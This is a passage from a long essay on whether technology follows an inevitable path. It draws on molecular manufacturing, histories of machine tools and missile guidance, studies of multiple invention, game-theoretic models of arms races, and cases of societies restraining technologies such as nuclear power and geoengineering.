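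Another group has moved far more atoms by a different method. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Researchers ‘reprogram’ materials by quickly rearranging their atoms* describes how a team led from MIT used an electron beam at room temperature to create more than 40,000 defects inside a crystal in about 40 minutes, or about 17 a second. In 1989, IBM researchers needed many hours to arrange 35 atoms on a surface.

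The beam is fast because it moves a whole column of chromium atoms at once. It spends about a second at each location, so it can cover about 2,400 locations in 40 minutes, and each movement must create roughly 17 defects. The operator can choose the location of each column but can't position its atoms individually. The method also needs a suitable crystal to start with, and it rearranges the atoms already there rather than building an object from parts. It could still be very useful for making quantum devices.

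Neither team credits AI with these results. The MIT group spent many years developing the algorithms that steer the beam, and Cowie and colleagues used conventional quantum chemistry for their simulations. So far, therefore, the most impressive atom placement of 2026 is weak evidence for the third premise.

### Faster simulations and robot chemists

AI could help more with the next round of tools. Chemists can calculate the forces between atoms from quantum mechanics, but the computing time for a standard calculation rises roughly with the cube of the number of atoms. A calculation for 10,000 atoms takes about a million times as long as one for 100. A neural network trained on many small calculations can estimate the forces instead. Its computing time rises roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, so the same increase makes it take only about 100 times as long.

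Such models would reduce the computation needed for the simulations of complete mechanisms that Jones found missing. But a network trained on quantum calculations will usually reproduce their errors. The two bond energies in the CBN work differed by only about 1 percent, so even a small error could reverse the prediction.

Automated laboratories can test predictions as well as make them. A robot prepares a sample and measures it, and a program uses the result to choose the next one. Many of these programs use Bayesian optimization, which estimates how good each untried recipe is likely to be and how uncertain that estimate is. The program can then choose recipes that are likely to be good or whose results would be most informative. *Hierarchical automation* describes how researchers have used such laboratories to discover materials and improve manufacturing processes.

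If this reduces a search from 400 experiments to 40, and each takes six hours, the robot finishes in ten days instead of 100. A faster computer won't shorten those ten days by much, because nearly all the time goes into the experiments.

These laboratories also handle matter in bulk, as chemists always have, but they could still help with molecular manufacturing because CBN's tools are made by ordinary chemistry. A robot might make dozens of variants of a tool in the time a chemist takes to make one. A person or an AI would then have to test each variant under a microscope at very low temperature, so the microscope would probably become the bottleneck.

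### Drexler's new case

In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler (2024) argued that AI had reopened the path he described in 1981 toward molecular manufacturing, which he now calls "generative nanotechnology". He wrote that, after 40 years of disappointing progress, the obstacle to designing proteins had "melted away". He admitted that a long chain of developments remained, from systems of proteins through several more generations of materials and devices. But he expected design to be the bottleneck again, and AI to determine how fast progress went.

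He has also tried to start the design work. According to *Drexler's nanotech software*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he launched MSEP.one, a free program for designing molecular machines. He hopes its users will build up a library of components and eventually design a complete factory in enough detail that critics have to change their objections. This is much like the design-ahead he described in 1986, except that volunteers are supposed to do the work instead of competing companies and countries.

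Some people expect AI to complete every step toward molecular manufacturing very quickly. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI, as saying that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would likely develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of starting to invent. Epoch AI replies that people should think harder about what it takes to build such things.

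Suppose there are five generations of machines between today's proteins and a useful factory, and each takes two years to design and two years to build and test, for a total of 20 years. If AI cut the design time to nothing, ten years of building and testing would remain. To finish in two years, it would also have to get each generation built and tested in less than five months. This isn't impossible, because better designs would mean fewer failed attempts and enough AI agents could run many experiments in parallel. But each generation needs tools that the previous one makes, so the agents couldn't work on all five at once.

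The evidence from 2026 suggests that Drexler is only partly right about the bottleneck. Better design clearly helped when Blue and colleagues changed one atom in their tool. At Boston College, though, the problems were dirt, a bent needle and a stuck motor, which a better design for the finished product wouldn't have fixed.

Drexler doesn't put much weight on the forecast. He called his essay a "heads-up" and wrote that AI was pivotal and physical technologies secondary. His reason was that more ordinary advances in robotics, production and automated research would have broadly similar effects. This is a big change from 1986, when he called the assembler the greatest technological breakthrough still to come.

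Funding may be less of an obstacle on the protein route than it was for Zyvex. Companies already want designed proteins for drugs, vaccines and industrial chemistry, which restores part of Drexler's original argument that each step would pay for itself. But a company that buys an enzyme wants it to work in a tank of liquid, and has no reason to pay extra for one that could also hold a workpiece steady. So customers may fund much better proteins but not the machines Drexler wants to make from them.

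CBN is even further from having a product to sell. Cowie and colleagues suggest their method could be used for molecular electronics and quantum devices, but for now their funding comes from the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company.

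## Does economic pressure decide which technologies are built?

A business can always make more money by cutting its costs. Rosenberg (1969) argued in *The Direction of Technological Change* that the profit motive therefore explains little about invention. If every firm always wants to save money, that wish can't explain why engineers solved one problem in 1825 and another in 1900, or why they left others alone. Rosenberg accepted that the ultimate incentives are economic, but thought them too "diffuse and general" to account for the order and timing of inventions.

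Economists had once thought that wages gave invention its direction. John Hicks wrote in 1932 that when labour becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. By 1960 W. E. G. Salter had pointed out a gap in this reasoning. A firm wants to reduce its total costs, so $5 saved on steel is worth as much to it as $5 saved on wages, however high wages are. (Hicks's view survives if researchers can cut any input by 10 percent with the same effort, because then the biggest bill is the best target.)

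Rosenberg's explanation is that most firms need results soon from the plant they already have, so they look for its worst constraint and try to remove it. When one part of a process improves, the parts around it become the new constraint, and the people who work there can see this. He compares the improved part to a good amplifier connected to a poor loudspeaker.

### Faster steel, heavier lathes

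His main example is high-speed steel, an alloy that Frederick W. Taylor and his associates showed at the Paris Exposition of 1900. Older cutting tools softened above about 350°F (180°C), so heavy cuts in hard metal were limited to 18 to 22 feet a minute. The new steel stayed hard up to about 1,100°F (590°C) and could cut at 80 to 100 feet a minute.

But the lathes of the time couldn't take the strain, and their other parts couldn't move fast enough. Toolmakers had to redesign the rest of the machine to benefit from the steel. Over the next decade they made the beds heavier and replaced the crude pulleys that set the speed with gears that the operator could change with a lever. Some of these inventions went well beyond what the steel required, and manufacturers found new uses for the stronger machines.

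Henry Bessemer's search for better steel also began with a mismatch between a design and its material. In 1854 he designed a gun that fired a heavier projectile, and concluded that cast iron wasn't strong enough for the gun to fire it safely. He applied for a patent on an improved metal within three weeks of the test firings.

Strikes could also direct the search for new machines. William Fairbairn, a Manchester engineer, developed a riveting machine because his boilermakers had walked out. By his account, two men and a boy with the machine could fix as many rivets in an hour as three men and a boy could fix by hand in a twelve-hour day, which cut the labour from 48 hours to 3. The saving would have been just as profitable before the strike, but Fairbairn didn't look for it until he had no boilermakers.

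Rosenberg warned that historical examples prove nothing by themselves, and all of his are cases where someone found a solution. They still cast some doubt on the idea of a race toward the limits of physics, because engineers who keep fixing the latest bottleneck will make steady progress, but not necessarily toward any particular goal.

### Missiles and airliners

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of the guidance systems in nuclear missiles, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie asks whether their decades of steady improvement in precision were inevitable. These systems use gyroscopes to track direction and accelerometers to measure changes in speed, and work out the missile's position without any outside signal. At intercontinental range, an error of one foot per second when the engines cut off puts the warhead roughly a mile off target. The first Minuteman missiles, in 1962, typically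 missed by about two kilometres. The MX missile of 1986 missed by about 100 metres.

A graph of missile accuracy over time would look much like Taniguchi's chart of machining accuracy, but MacKenzie argued that the improvement was the work of particular institutions rather than a natural trend. In the late 1940s, sceptics such as the physicist George Gamow doubted that inertial navigation could work over long distances, partly because an accelerometer can't distinguish gravity from acceleration. Charles Stark Draper, who ran a laboratory at MIT, had to persuade military sponsors that it could, and in 1953 he flew across the United States in a plane navigated by a prototype. The Air Force then had its own reasons to pay for accuracy, because it wanted to be able to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, which would give its land-based missiles a job that the Navy's submarines couldn't do.

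Silos are hardened, so a warhead has to land close to one to destroy it. The distance at which a bomb can destroy a silo grows only with the cube root of the bomb's power, so halving the typical miss helps as much as making the bomb eight times as powerful. A miss of a kilometre matters much less against a city. The Navy intended its first Polaris missiles, which entered service in 1960, mainly for cities, and it put reliability and delivery dates ahead of accuracy. It had no submarine missile that could threaten the hardest silos until Trident II in 1990.

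Airlines bought navigation systems based on the same principles, but once the error was down to about one nautical mile per hour of flight, they had little use for further accuracy. They wanted systems that broke down less often and cost less to run, and suppliers worked on that instead.

MacKenzie thought a steady trend of this kind is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people invest in the improvements they expect. Flamm said much the same about Moore's law.

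The missile history is consistent with the premise that buyers reward precision, since the Air Force paid heavily for it. But the Air Force's demand depended on a strategy that American institutions argued about for years. The Navy went without highly accurate missiles for three decades, even though rivalry with the Soviet Union was intense throughout.

### The machinist's tape

The historian David Noble made a similar argument about machine tools in *Forces of Production* (1984). In the late 1940s, engineers had two ways to automate a machine tool. With record-playback, which General Electric was developing, a skilled machinist made the first part while the machine recorded the movements on magnetic tape, and the machine then played back the tape to make more parts. With numerical control, a programmer worked out the cutter's path from the drawing and coded it as numbers, so nobody had to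 make the part by hand first.

Numerical control won out over record-playback, but Noble didn't think efficiency was the reason. The US Air Force paid MIT to develop numerical control from 1949, and later paid to put more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories. Noble estimated that the military spent at least $62 million on it in ten years. Record-playback had no such customer. He also argued that managers liked numerical control because it moved decisions from the shop floor, where machinists could set the pace, to an office. General Electric had been through a major strike in 1946.

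Numerical control did have a technical advantage for the Air Force. Aircraft makers wanted parts with complicated curved surfaces, and machinists can't record a surface they can't cut accurately by hand. Noble's case is stronger for the simpler parts that made up most metalworking, where a recording might have been cheaper than a program.

Managers also got less control than they had hoped. Tools wear, castings vary and programs contain mistakes, so factories still needed skilled people beside the machines. When microprocessors became cheap, machinists could write and change programs at the machine itself. Record-playback survived in paint-spraying robots, because a good sprayer's movements are easier to record than to calculate.

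Beretta's gains from numerical control don't settle the dispute, because they were measured against its older machines rather than record-playback. Nobody knows how well record-playback would have worked if it had also had a $62 million programme.

### How an early lead can last

Once there were trained programmers and established suppliers for numerical control, a factory that preferred record-playback would have had to do without both. This is an example of path dependence, an idea the economist Paul David made famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), about the standard keyboard layout. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought them because typists knew the layout. Another economist, W. Brian Arthur, showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how a market can settle on the worse of two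 technologies without anyone making a mistake.

Suppose two technologies both improve as more people use them. If n people have already chosen a technology, the next buyer gets a benefit of

A: 10 + n

B: 4 + 3n

The first buyer can get 10 from A or 4 from B, and chooses A. The second can get 11 from A or 4 from B, so they also choose A, as does every later buyer. The eleventh buyer gets 20 from A, but would have got 34 from B if the first ten had all chosen B.

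Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected to this kind of argument in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that if B is so much better in the long run, somebody can profit by getting it started. The owner of B could pay the first buyer 6 and the second buyer 3 to choose it. The third buyer would find the two equally good, and later buyers would choose B without being paid. For a subsidy of 9, the first eleven buyers would get 44 more from B than they would have got from A. Liebowitz and Margolis also doubted David's example, because the best-known evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard came from a trial in which Dvorak was probably involved.

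The objection holds when someone can see early on that B will improve faster and can collect enough of the later gains to cover the subsidy. A patent holder with a better connector might be able to do both, but an investor in molecular manufacturing could not count on doing either.

Maas, a researcher in AI governance, points to Sarah Hooker's argument that research ideas in AI often win because they suit the computers available at the time, which she calls the "hardware lottery". Neural networks did poorly for decades on ordinary processors, then did very well on graphics chips that manufacturers had developed for video games. Demand for video games therefore helped determine when this kind of AI became practical. Maas doesn't think this lock-in to the available hardware was permanent.

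### Two filings on one day

However, many inventions have had more than one inventor. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once need explaining. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, one of Merton's more plausible arguments was that scientists worry a lot about being first, as if someone else would soon make the same discovery. A discovery may therefore have been made only once because rivals stopped working on it when they heard the news.

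Barnett and colleagues use this pattern to argue that people discover technologies rather than choose them. Hall and Héroult both smelted aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly first ran his jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876, with Bell's the fifth filing that day and Gray's the thirty-ninth.

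Barnett and colleagues compare the Aztecs with the Spanish to argue the same point over a much longer period. Besides irrigation, money and tax officials, both societies had street grids around central plazas, dyed cotton cloth, monumental stone buildings, standing armies and the concept of zero. They conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. If so, even if Noble and MacKenzie are right about every committee and contract, a different committee would still have produced the same machine.

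The paired inventors drew on the same science and technology, though. Hall and Héroult could read the same chemistry, and dynamos had recently made large electric currents cheap on both sides of the Atlantic. Whittle and von Ohain knew the same thermodynamics. These cases are good evidence that Western engineering didn't depend on any one of these men, but much weaker evidence that a society with a different science, or with no interest in fast aircraft, would have produced the same inventions.

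### Counting the twins

The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of famous cases in which two people independently made the same discovery doesn't show how common such cases are. The list leaves out every discovery that only one person made.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied a field with much better records. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each result in a shared database before publication. The database keeps the result secret until the paper is published, usually two to six months later, so two teams can deposit the same structure without knowing about each other. Of 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017, 5 percent were in such a race. A team's overall chance of being in a race and losing it was about 3 percent, although the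 biologists Hill and Stein surveyed guessed 27 percent.

Clancy used rates like these to estimate what would happen if the original discoverer had dropped the idea. If somebody else has a chance p of making the discovery each year, the chance that nobody makes it in 20 years is

(1 − p)²⁰

If an ordinary discovery has a 2 to 3 percent chance of being made each year, between 54 and 67 percent of such discoveries would still be missing after two decades.

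This depends heavily on what period the 3 percent covers. Clancy treats it as roughly a year's risk, but the teams Hill and Stein studied were at risk only for the few months between deposit and publication. If 3 percent is the risk over four months, and rivals are equally likely to finish at any time, the chance that nobody else solves the structure in 20 years is 16 percent. That is probably too low, since rivals may well start together when a new technique becomes available. The true figure for structural biology could be anywhere between 16 percent and the figure based on a one-year period.

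Other counts are lower but harder to interpret. From 1998 to 2014, according to Clancy, US patent officials decided 1,329 disputes between people claiming the same invention, or about 0.02 percent of the patents from those years. But Bikard explains in INSEAD Knowledge that several teams can share credit for a discovery in science but usually not in technology, so an inventor who comes second may leave no record. He found 10,927 pairs of what he calls twin ideas by looking for scientific papers that other researchers repeatedly cite together in the same brackets. This method finds only pairs with enough citations, so it can't show how often twins occur.

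Multiple invention is much more common among important inventions. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, examined 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 for *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). For 105 of them, more than one person had described a workable idea or tried to build it, and for 72, more than one had succeeded or come close. Potter excluded obvious copying where he could. For example, Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanising rubber, but Hancock had first studied a sample of Goodyear's.

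Some of Potter's cases show how far an idea can be from a working product. Julius Lilienfeld patented a kind of transistor in 1926, when the materials to make one almost certainly didn't exist. Bell Labs found out about his patent only when it went to patent its own transistor in 1948.

Important problems probably have more people trying to solve them. Hill and Stein write in *Race to the Bottom* that the scientific projects with the most potential attract the most competitors, who then rush the work. Clancy reports that the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. He thinks an important idea might have a 10 percent chance of being independently discovered each year, which would leave a 12 percent chance that nobody finds it in 20 years.

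In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) offers a statistical argument for convergence. The psychologist Dean Simonton counted the discoverers in each of 1,546 cases of parallel discovery. The number per case fitted a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events follow. This suggested that luck mostly determines who discovers what.

But the same distribution also predicts how many ideas nobody finds. If an idea has λ discoverers on average, the chance that it has exactly k is

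λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

If ideas have one discoverer on average (λ = 1), 37 percent have none, 37 percent have one, and 26 percent have two or more. A long list of ideas with multiple discoverers is therefore consistent with many missed ideas. Ideas that attract many people are rarely missed; with λ = 5, fewer than 1 percent have no discoverer.

People pursue an idea only if they think it will work. According to Drexler, molecular manufacturing would bring one of the largest rewards in the history of technology, but very few scientists have tried to build it.

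### Toy wheels and Soviet mathematics

If technology follows one course, groups that lose contact should keep making the same discoveries. Clancy describes two tests of this. During the First World War, scientists on the two sides could hardly read each other's journals, and the share of their citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85 percent. The titles of the two sides' papers also grew less similar each year until the war ended.

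During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up whole fields that Americans had barely explored. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When the barriers came down in 1990, he found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

The Aztec comparison is also questionable in its details. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people can push a wheelbarrow or pull a cart by hand, and that the Aztecs already had slaves carrying loads.

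A broad description also makes two societies' technologies look more alike. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had agriculture, cities and armies, but after 10,000 years of separate development, only the Spanish had steel, gunpowder and ocean-going ships. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that separate societies develop roughly the same technologies soon enough to compete with each other, although they could still develop them in the same order.

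Another danger is circular reasoning. Maas, in *No True Scotland*, warns that if people count only societies with writing, stone monuments and standing armies as civilisations, then all civilisations have them by definition. Cahokia, in North America, became a large hierarchical society without writing. The record is also biased toward what survives. In the second century the Kushan built wooden towers, perhaps 400 to 700 feet tall, in what is now Peshawar. Lightning eventually burned them down, and nobody knows what they looked like.

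Maas's point cuts both ways, because an incomplete record could be hiding similarities as well as differences.

### Inventions that came late

Potter also tried to measure how long inventions take to appear after they become possible. He asked Anthropic's Claude to estimate the earliest plausible date for each of 166 major inventions, and the date by which each would have been straightforward. By Claude's estimates, 64 percent were made within 50 years of the earliest plausible date, and 90 percent within 50 years of becoming straightforward. All 60 of the inventions made after 1900 came within 50 years of becoming straightforward, and three quarters of them came within ten. (Roughly) Daily reprints much of Potter's account.

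But 30 of the inventions came more than a century late on average, and eight came more than a thousand years late. Some of these delays have good explanations. Nobody needed barbed wire until people wanted to fence off huge areas of grazing land. Someone in antiquity could have built a wooden two-wheeler to push along with the feet, but it wouldn't have been much use, and a practical bicycle needed late nineteenth-century manufacturing. Potter couldn't find an obvious explanation for other delays, such as those of the safety pin and Blanchard's gunstock lathe.

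Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) calls it reassuring that most useful technologies arrive soon after they become possible. The data support Barnett and colleagues on timing, at least since 1900. Barnett and colleagues also say that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, came only about two years after enough computing power for it became available.

Still, Potter's list includes only things that somebody invented. It can't include machines that people could have built in 1850 but still haven't thought of, even though those have the longest delays. The dates are also an AI's guesses, as Potter acknowledges, and it is easy to underestimate how hard an idea was to think of once everybody knows it.

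In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy argues that path dependence is probably strong enough to greatly change the timing, order and details of technology, but that the major technologies would tend to appear eventually in some form.

### What competition selects

The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism that would produce this mixture in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He noted that historians who study a single laboratory see people making choices, while writers who study whole centuries see trends that nobody seems able to change. Both can be right because they study different scales.

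Dafoe called his mechanism military–economic adaptationism. Societies can try many combinations of tools and institutions, but if one makes a country much richer or stronger, its rivals have to copy it, find something equally good, or risk defeat. Over time, this competition limits the range of societies that survive. It selects for broad capabilities, such as being able to hit a target on another continent. When two designs provide a capability about equally well, competition favors neither, and the choice may depend on a budget or an ambitious engineer.

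The Cold War fits this fairly well. Soviet and American mathematics developed separately for decades, but both countries built hydrogen bombs, long-range rockets and computers. Spying helped, though copying a rival is part of how the pressure works. But the US Navy could choose less accurate missiles, because its missiles could already do their assigned job.

The strength of the effect depends on the size of the advantage and the time available. Suppose a technology raises a country's growth from 2 percent a year to 3 percent. Its economy would take 71 years to double relative to that of a neighbour without the technology. If growth rose to 7 percent, that would take less than 15 years. Many things can happen to either country in 71 years, so a small advantage may never be decisive. The effect also requires that the country have real rivals and that the technology have no good substitute.

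Drago's main complaint about Barnett and colleagues applies here too. They say people can't resist technologies with decisive advantages, but if anyone names a technology that people did resist, they can answer that its advantage wasn't decisive. To avoid this, defenders of the theory have to estimate a technology's advantage before they know whether it spread.

Most of the conditions are missing for molecular manufacturing. No country has it, so none is losing wars or markets for lack of it. The early steps give little advantage, and competition rewards a technology only for what it can do now. Bottlenecks of the kind Rosenberg described don't add much pressure either. His toolmakers had working lathes with one weak part, but hardly any factory is held back because it can't place carbon atoms one at a time. Quantum computing comes closest to needing such precision, but it needs only a few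 phosphorus atoms in the right places.

Competition might well select cheap, fast, precise manufacturing, but robots, better chips and designed proteins could supply much of that without a factory like the one in *Nanosystems*. Drexler himself now expects more ordinary advances to have broadly similar effects. The conditions would change at once if such a factory ever worked. Dafoe's theory is much better at explaining why a technology like that would spread than how anyone would get the first one.

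Machine intelligence meets the conditions much more fully. Its developers have rivals, its advantage in some computer work is already measurable, and the main alternative is to have a person do the work.

Markets didn't pay for all the early steps, though. Drago notes that OpenAI began as a nonprofit with about a billion dollars from donors who expected no return. Google published its paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, though secrecy might have been more profitable. He thinks such decisions brought advanced AI forward by decades. That is a guess, and the short wait for GPT-4 suggests that somebody else might have followed fairly soon, but the decisions did affect who built advanced AI and when.

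Barnett and colleagues go beyond predicting a broad capability and say that AI will replace workers entirely. Dafoe's theory supports them where the last human step slows the work a lot and the fastest competitor wins. If a person has to approve each move in a cyberattack, a rival whose software needs no approval could strike first. A hospital that keeps doctors checking its AI's work is at less risk of losing to competitors, because they face the same liability laws.

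## Can societies refuse a technology that pays?

Liability laws can protect a cautious hospital because they bind its competitors too. Most of the pressure to adopt a technology comes from rivals who are free to adopt it, so a rule that covers every rival removes most of it. The fourth premise, that those who hold back lose, is therefore strongest between countries, because no government makes rules for all of them.

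Drexler drew the same conclusion about AI in 1986. He thought only a powerful world state could stop AI research everywhere. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement by 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies, describes a similar difficulty. The employees wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together.

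### A race between two countries

Suppose two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to build a powerful technology or hold back. In this table, the first number is the value of the outcome to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If country B holds back, country A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and nothing by holding back. A does better by building in either case, and so does B. Both therefore build and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they call the result an equilibrium because neither country can do better by changing only its own choice.

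Inspections can change the result. Suppose the countries sign a treaty to hold back, and inspectors have a chance d of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to build too. A country that cheats on an honest partner then gets 1 if inspectors catch it and 4 if they don't, for an average of

4 − 3d

This is less than 3 if d is more than one third, so the inspectors don't have to be very good to make cheating a bad bet.

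But both countries building is still an equilibrium, because a country that expects its partner to cheat will want to cheat as well. If A thinks B has a chance p of keeping the treaty, A does better by keeping it when

p > (1 − d) / 2d

Good inspections make up for a lot of mistrust. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, A has to think B is more likely than not to comply. If they catch 80 percent, A only has to think there is a 12.5 percent chance that B will comply.

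Fear of the technology can also change the result, even without a treaty. Suppose building it brings a 10 percent chance of a disaster worth −10 to both countries, whoever causes it. Building alone is then worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6, which is less than the 3 that A gets if both hold back. If B builds anyway, A gets −1 by holding back and −0.1 by building, so it builds too. Each country will therefore hold back only if it expects the other to do the same. But if a race made both countries careless and raised the risk to 20 percent, building would be worth −1.2 to A, and A would do better to hold back and get −1, even while B built.

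Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, argued that AI differs from an ordinary arms race because the winner may be the AI itself rather than one of the sides. This can restrain both countries only if both believe it. If B thinks the risk is only 2 percent, it values building alone at 3.72 and will build.

The table also assumes that B can build just as well without A. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones, and could steal American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the United States would lose less by holding back than the table suggests, at least while it was ahead.

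A government can solve the problem between companies in its own country by penalizing any that build. In this game, a penalty greater than 1 makes holding back the better choice whatever the other company does. Nobody can impose such a penalty on a powerful country, which is why Drexler's world state seemed necessary. A treaty with good inspections could partly serve the same purpose.

People can also get better at making such treaties. In the early 1950s, neither superpower had a reliable way to count the other's weapons from a distance. By 1972 they had satellites that could, and they signed an agreement that froze the number of missile launchers each side had. Anyone who argues that competition can't be restrained has to assume that inspections and institutions won't improve enough to matter. AI might improve them, for example by searching satellite images or company records, but it might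 also make the race too fast for negotiators to keep up.

### What the bans achieved

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, accept that people sometimes restrain a technology. They say this is easy when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price, and they think we learn little from restraint when the technology would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think people can delay a technology that gives a quick and overwhelming advantage, or regulate its use, but can't forgo it.

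Nuclear power is their example of a technology with substitutes, since a country without it can burn coal or gas. But coal and gas were not always close substitutes. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, examined nuclear power as one of three cases of restraint. Its summary, *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023), reports that some countries gave up tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year by preventing or obstructing nuclear plants. Italy banned them, and safety oversight in the United States raised the cost of building one tenfold.

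Restraint also made the substitutes for nuclear power look better, because it helped make new nuclear plants more expensive. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of a new plant by a constant fraction, as usually happens with new technologies. If that fraction were 20 percent, five doublings would cut the cost by two thirds. After 1970, costs rose instead. Korzekwa attributes this partly to regulation and public opposition, which left engineers with fewer plants to learn from.

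Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons a better test, because they have no close substitute. Only nine countries have them, although many others could build them. South Africa built six and then dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000.

Nobody has persuaded the great powers to give up nuclear weapons, which supports Barnett and colleagues' claim that countries won't all refuse a useful technology. The case gives less support to the premise that those who hold back lose. Germany and Japan didn't build nuclear weapons, and they became two of the richest countries in the world. Barnett and colleagues could reasonably say that American protection was a substitute for having their own. But then the premise would allow most countries to refuse even the most powerful weapon, as long as they had a reliable ally.

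Two of the other cases are about keeping a technology from foreigners. In the early nineteenth century, Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad and other countries built up their own industries. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let the government read encrypted messages. Barnett and colleagues say these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. They also say the government prosecuted developers, though its best-known investigation, of the programmer Phil Zimmermann, ended without charges.

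Neither government wanted to do without the technology. British manufacturers used the machines, and American banks and soldiers used encryption. These cases show how hard it is to keep a useful design secret once many people know it, especially when copying it costs nothing. They don't show what happens when a country rejects the technology itself. Secrecy has also lasted much longer in other cases, such as silk-making, which China kept from spreading west for centuries even though foreigners paid very high prices for silk.

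Barnett and colleagues find human cloning the hardest case. They call it an apparently genuine counterexample, but point out that it has been feasible for only about one generation and would take decades or centuries to give a country much of an advantage. This seems right, because a clone of a great scientist would need about 20 years to grow up and might then choose another career. A government that bans cloning therefore loses nothing in the near future and can change its mind if a rival gets ahead. But a generation of restraint is still a long time, and a ban on AI that lasted until the 2050s would have achieved something.

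### Could anything refute the rule?

In his reply for the Cosmos Institute, Drago calls the Mechanize founders' position "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. He complains that nobody could refute the position. The same complaint applies to the founders' rule about restraint, because "substitute" and "quick" are vague enough to fit almost any case.

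The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty against them, which had no inspections, opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it but continued its programme in secret, which Korzekwa cites as the best example of a government doing something widely condemned because it thought it could get away with it. The United States therefore abstained while its main rival built, as in the top right corner of the table, and was not overtaken. But it still had nuclear weapons, so a defender of the rule can say that it had a substitute.

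The defender may well be right about this, but testing it would require a prediction made in advance. Barnett and colleagues could predict, for example, that if AI doubles a country's output within ten years of its adoption, no rich country will keep a ban on it for more than 20 years. A rich country that kept its ban for 30 years while its neighbours doubled their output would prove them wrong. No technology has ever doubled a country's output that quickly, so there is no historical case to test the prediction against, and their confidence about AI goes beyond their evidence.

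Drago also argues that if restraint needs a substitute, people who want restraint can create one on purpose. Solar and wind power used to cost far more than coal, but governments and investors who were worried about the climate paid for them until they became cheap enough to compete. The ban on chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, worked similarly, because chemical companies developed many of the replacements once they expected restrictions.

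Drago wants people to do this for AI, with systems that help workers instead of replacing them and with very capable tools for single fields, such as AlphaFold. He expects workers to pay well for anything that keeps them employable. This would redirect the technology rather than refuse it, and it depends on the substitute staying competitive. A solar panel only has to produce electricity at a price similar to a coal plant's, but a worker with an AI assistant has to keep up with an AI that works alone, which will be difficult wherever the worker is the slowest part of the job. Drago also admits that renewable energy had decades to catch up before the worst effects of climate change, and that AI may not leave as much time.

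### Temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but didn't pursue it because of concern about harm that would fall mostly on others. It excludes cases in which people held back only because they feared being hurt themselves. Its researchers studied nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials.

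Geoengineering here means cooling the Earth, for example by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. By Korzekwa's figures, it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. A country that paid the full cost and received only 1 percent of the benefit would at least break even, yet no country has done it. Climate scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments, objecting that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, although that is hard to show without experiments.

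A few respected scientists can have a lot of influence at this stage. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, published a paper on using particles to cool the Earth. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had increased more than 20-fold. A taboo had kept most scientists away from the subject for years, but it may not have been very strong if one person could weaken it so much.

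In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, saving many thousands of lives and billions or even trillions of dollars. But nobody ran one until several vaccines had passed ordinary trials. Korzekwa thinks this is partly because people blame a regulator who approves something harmful, but hardly notice one who blocks something useful.

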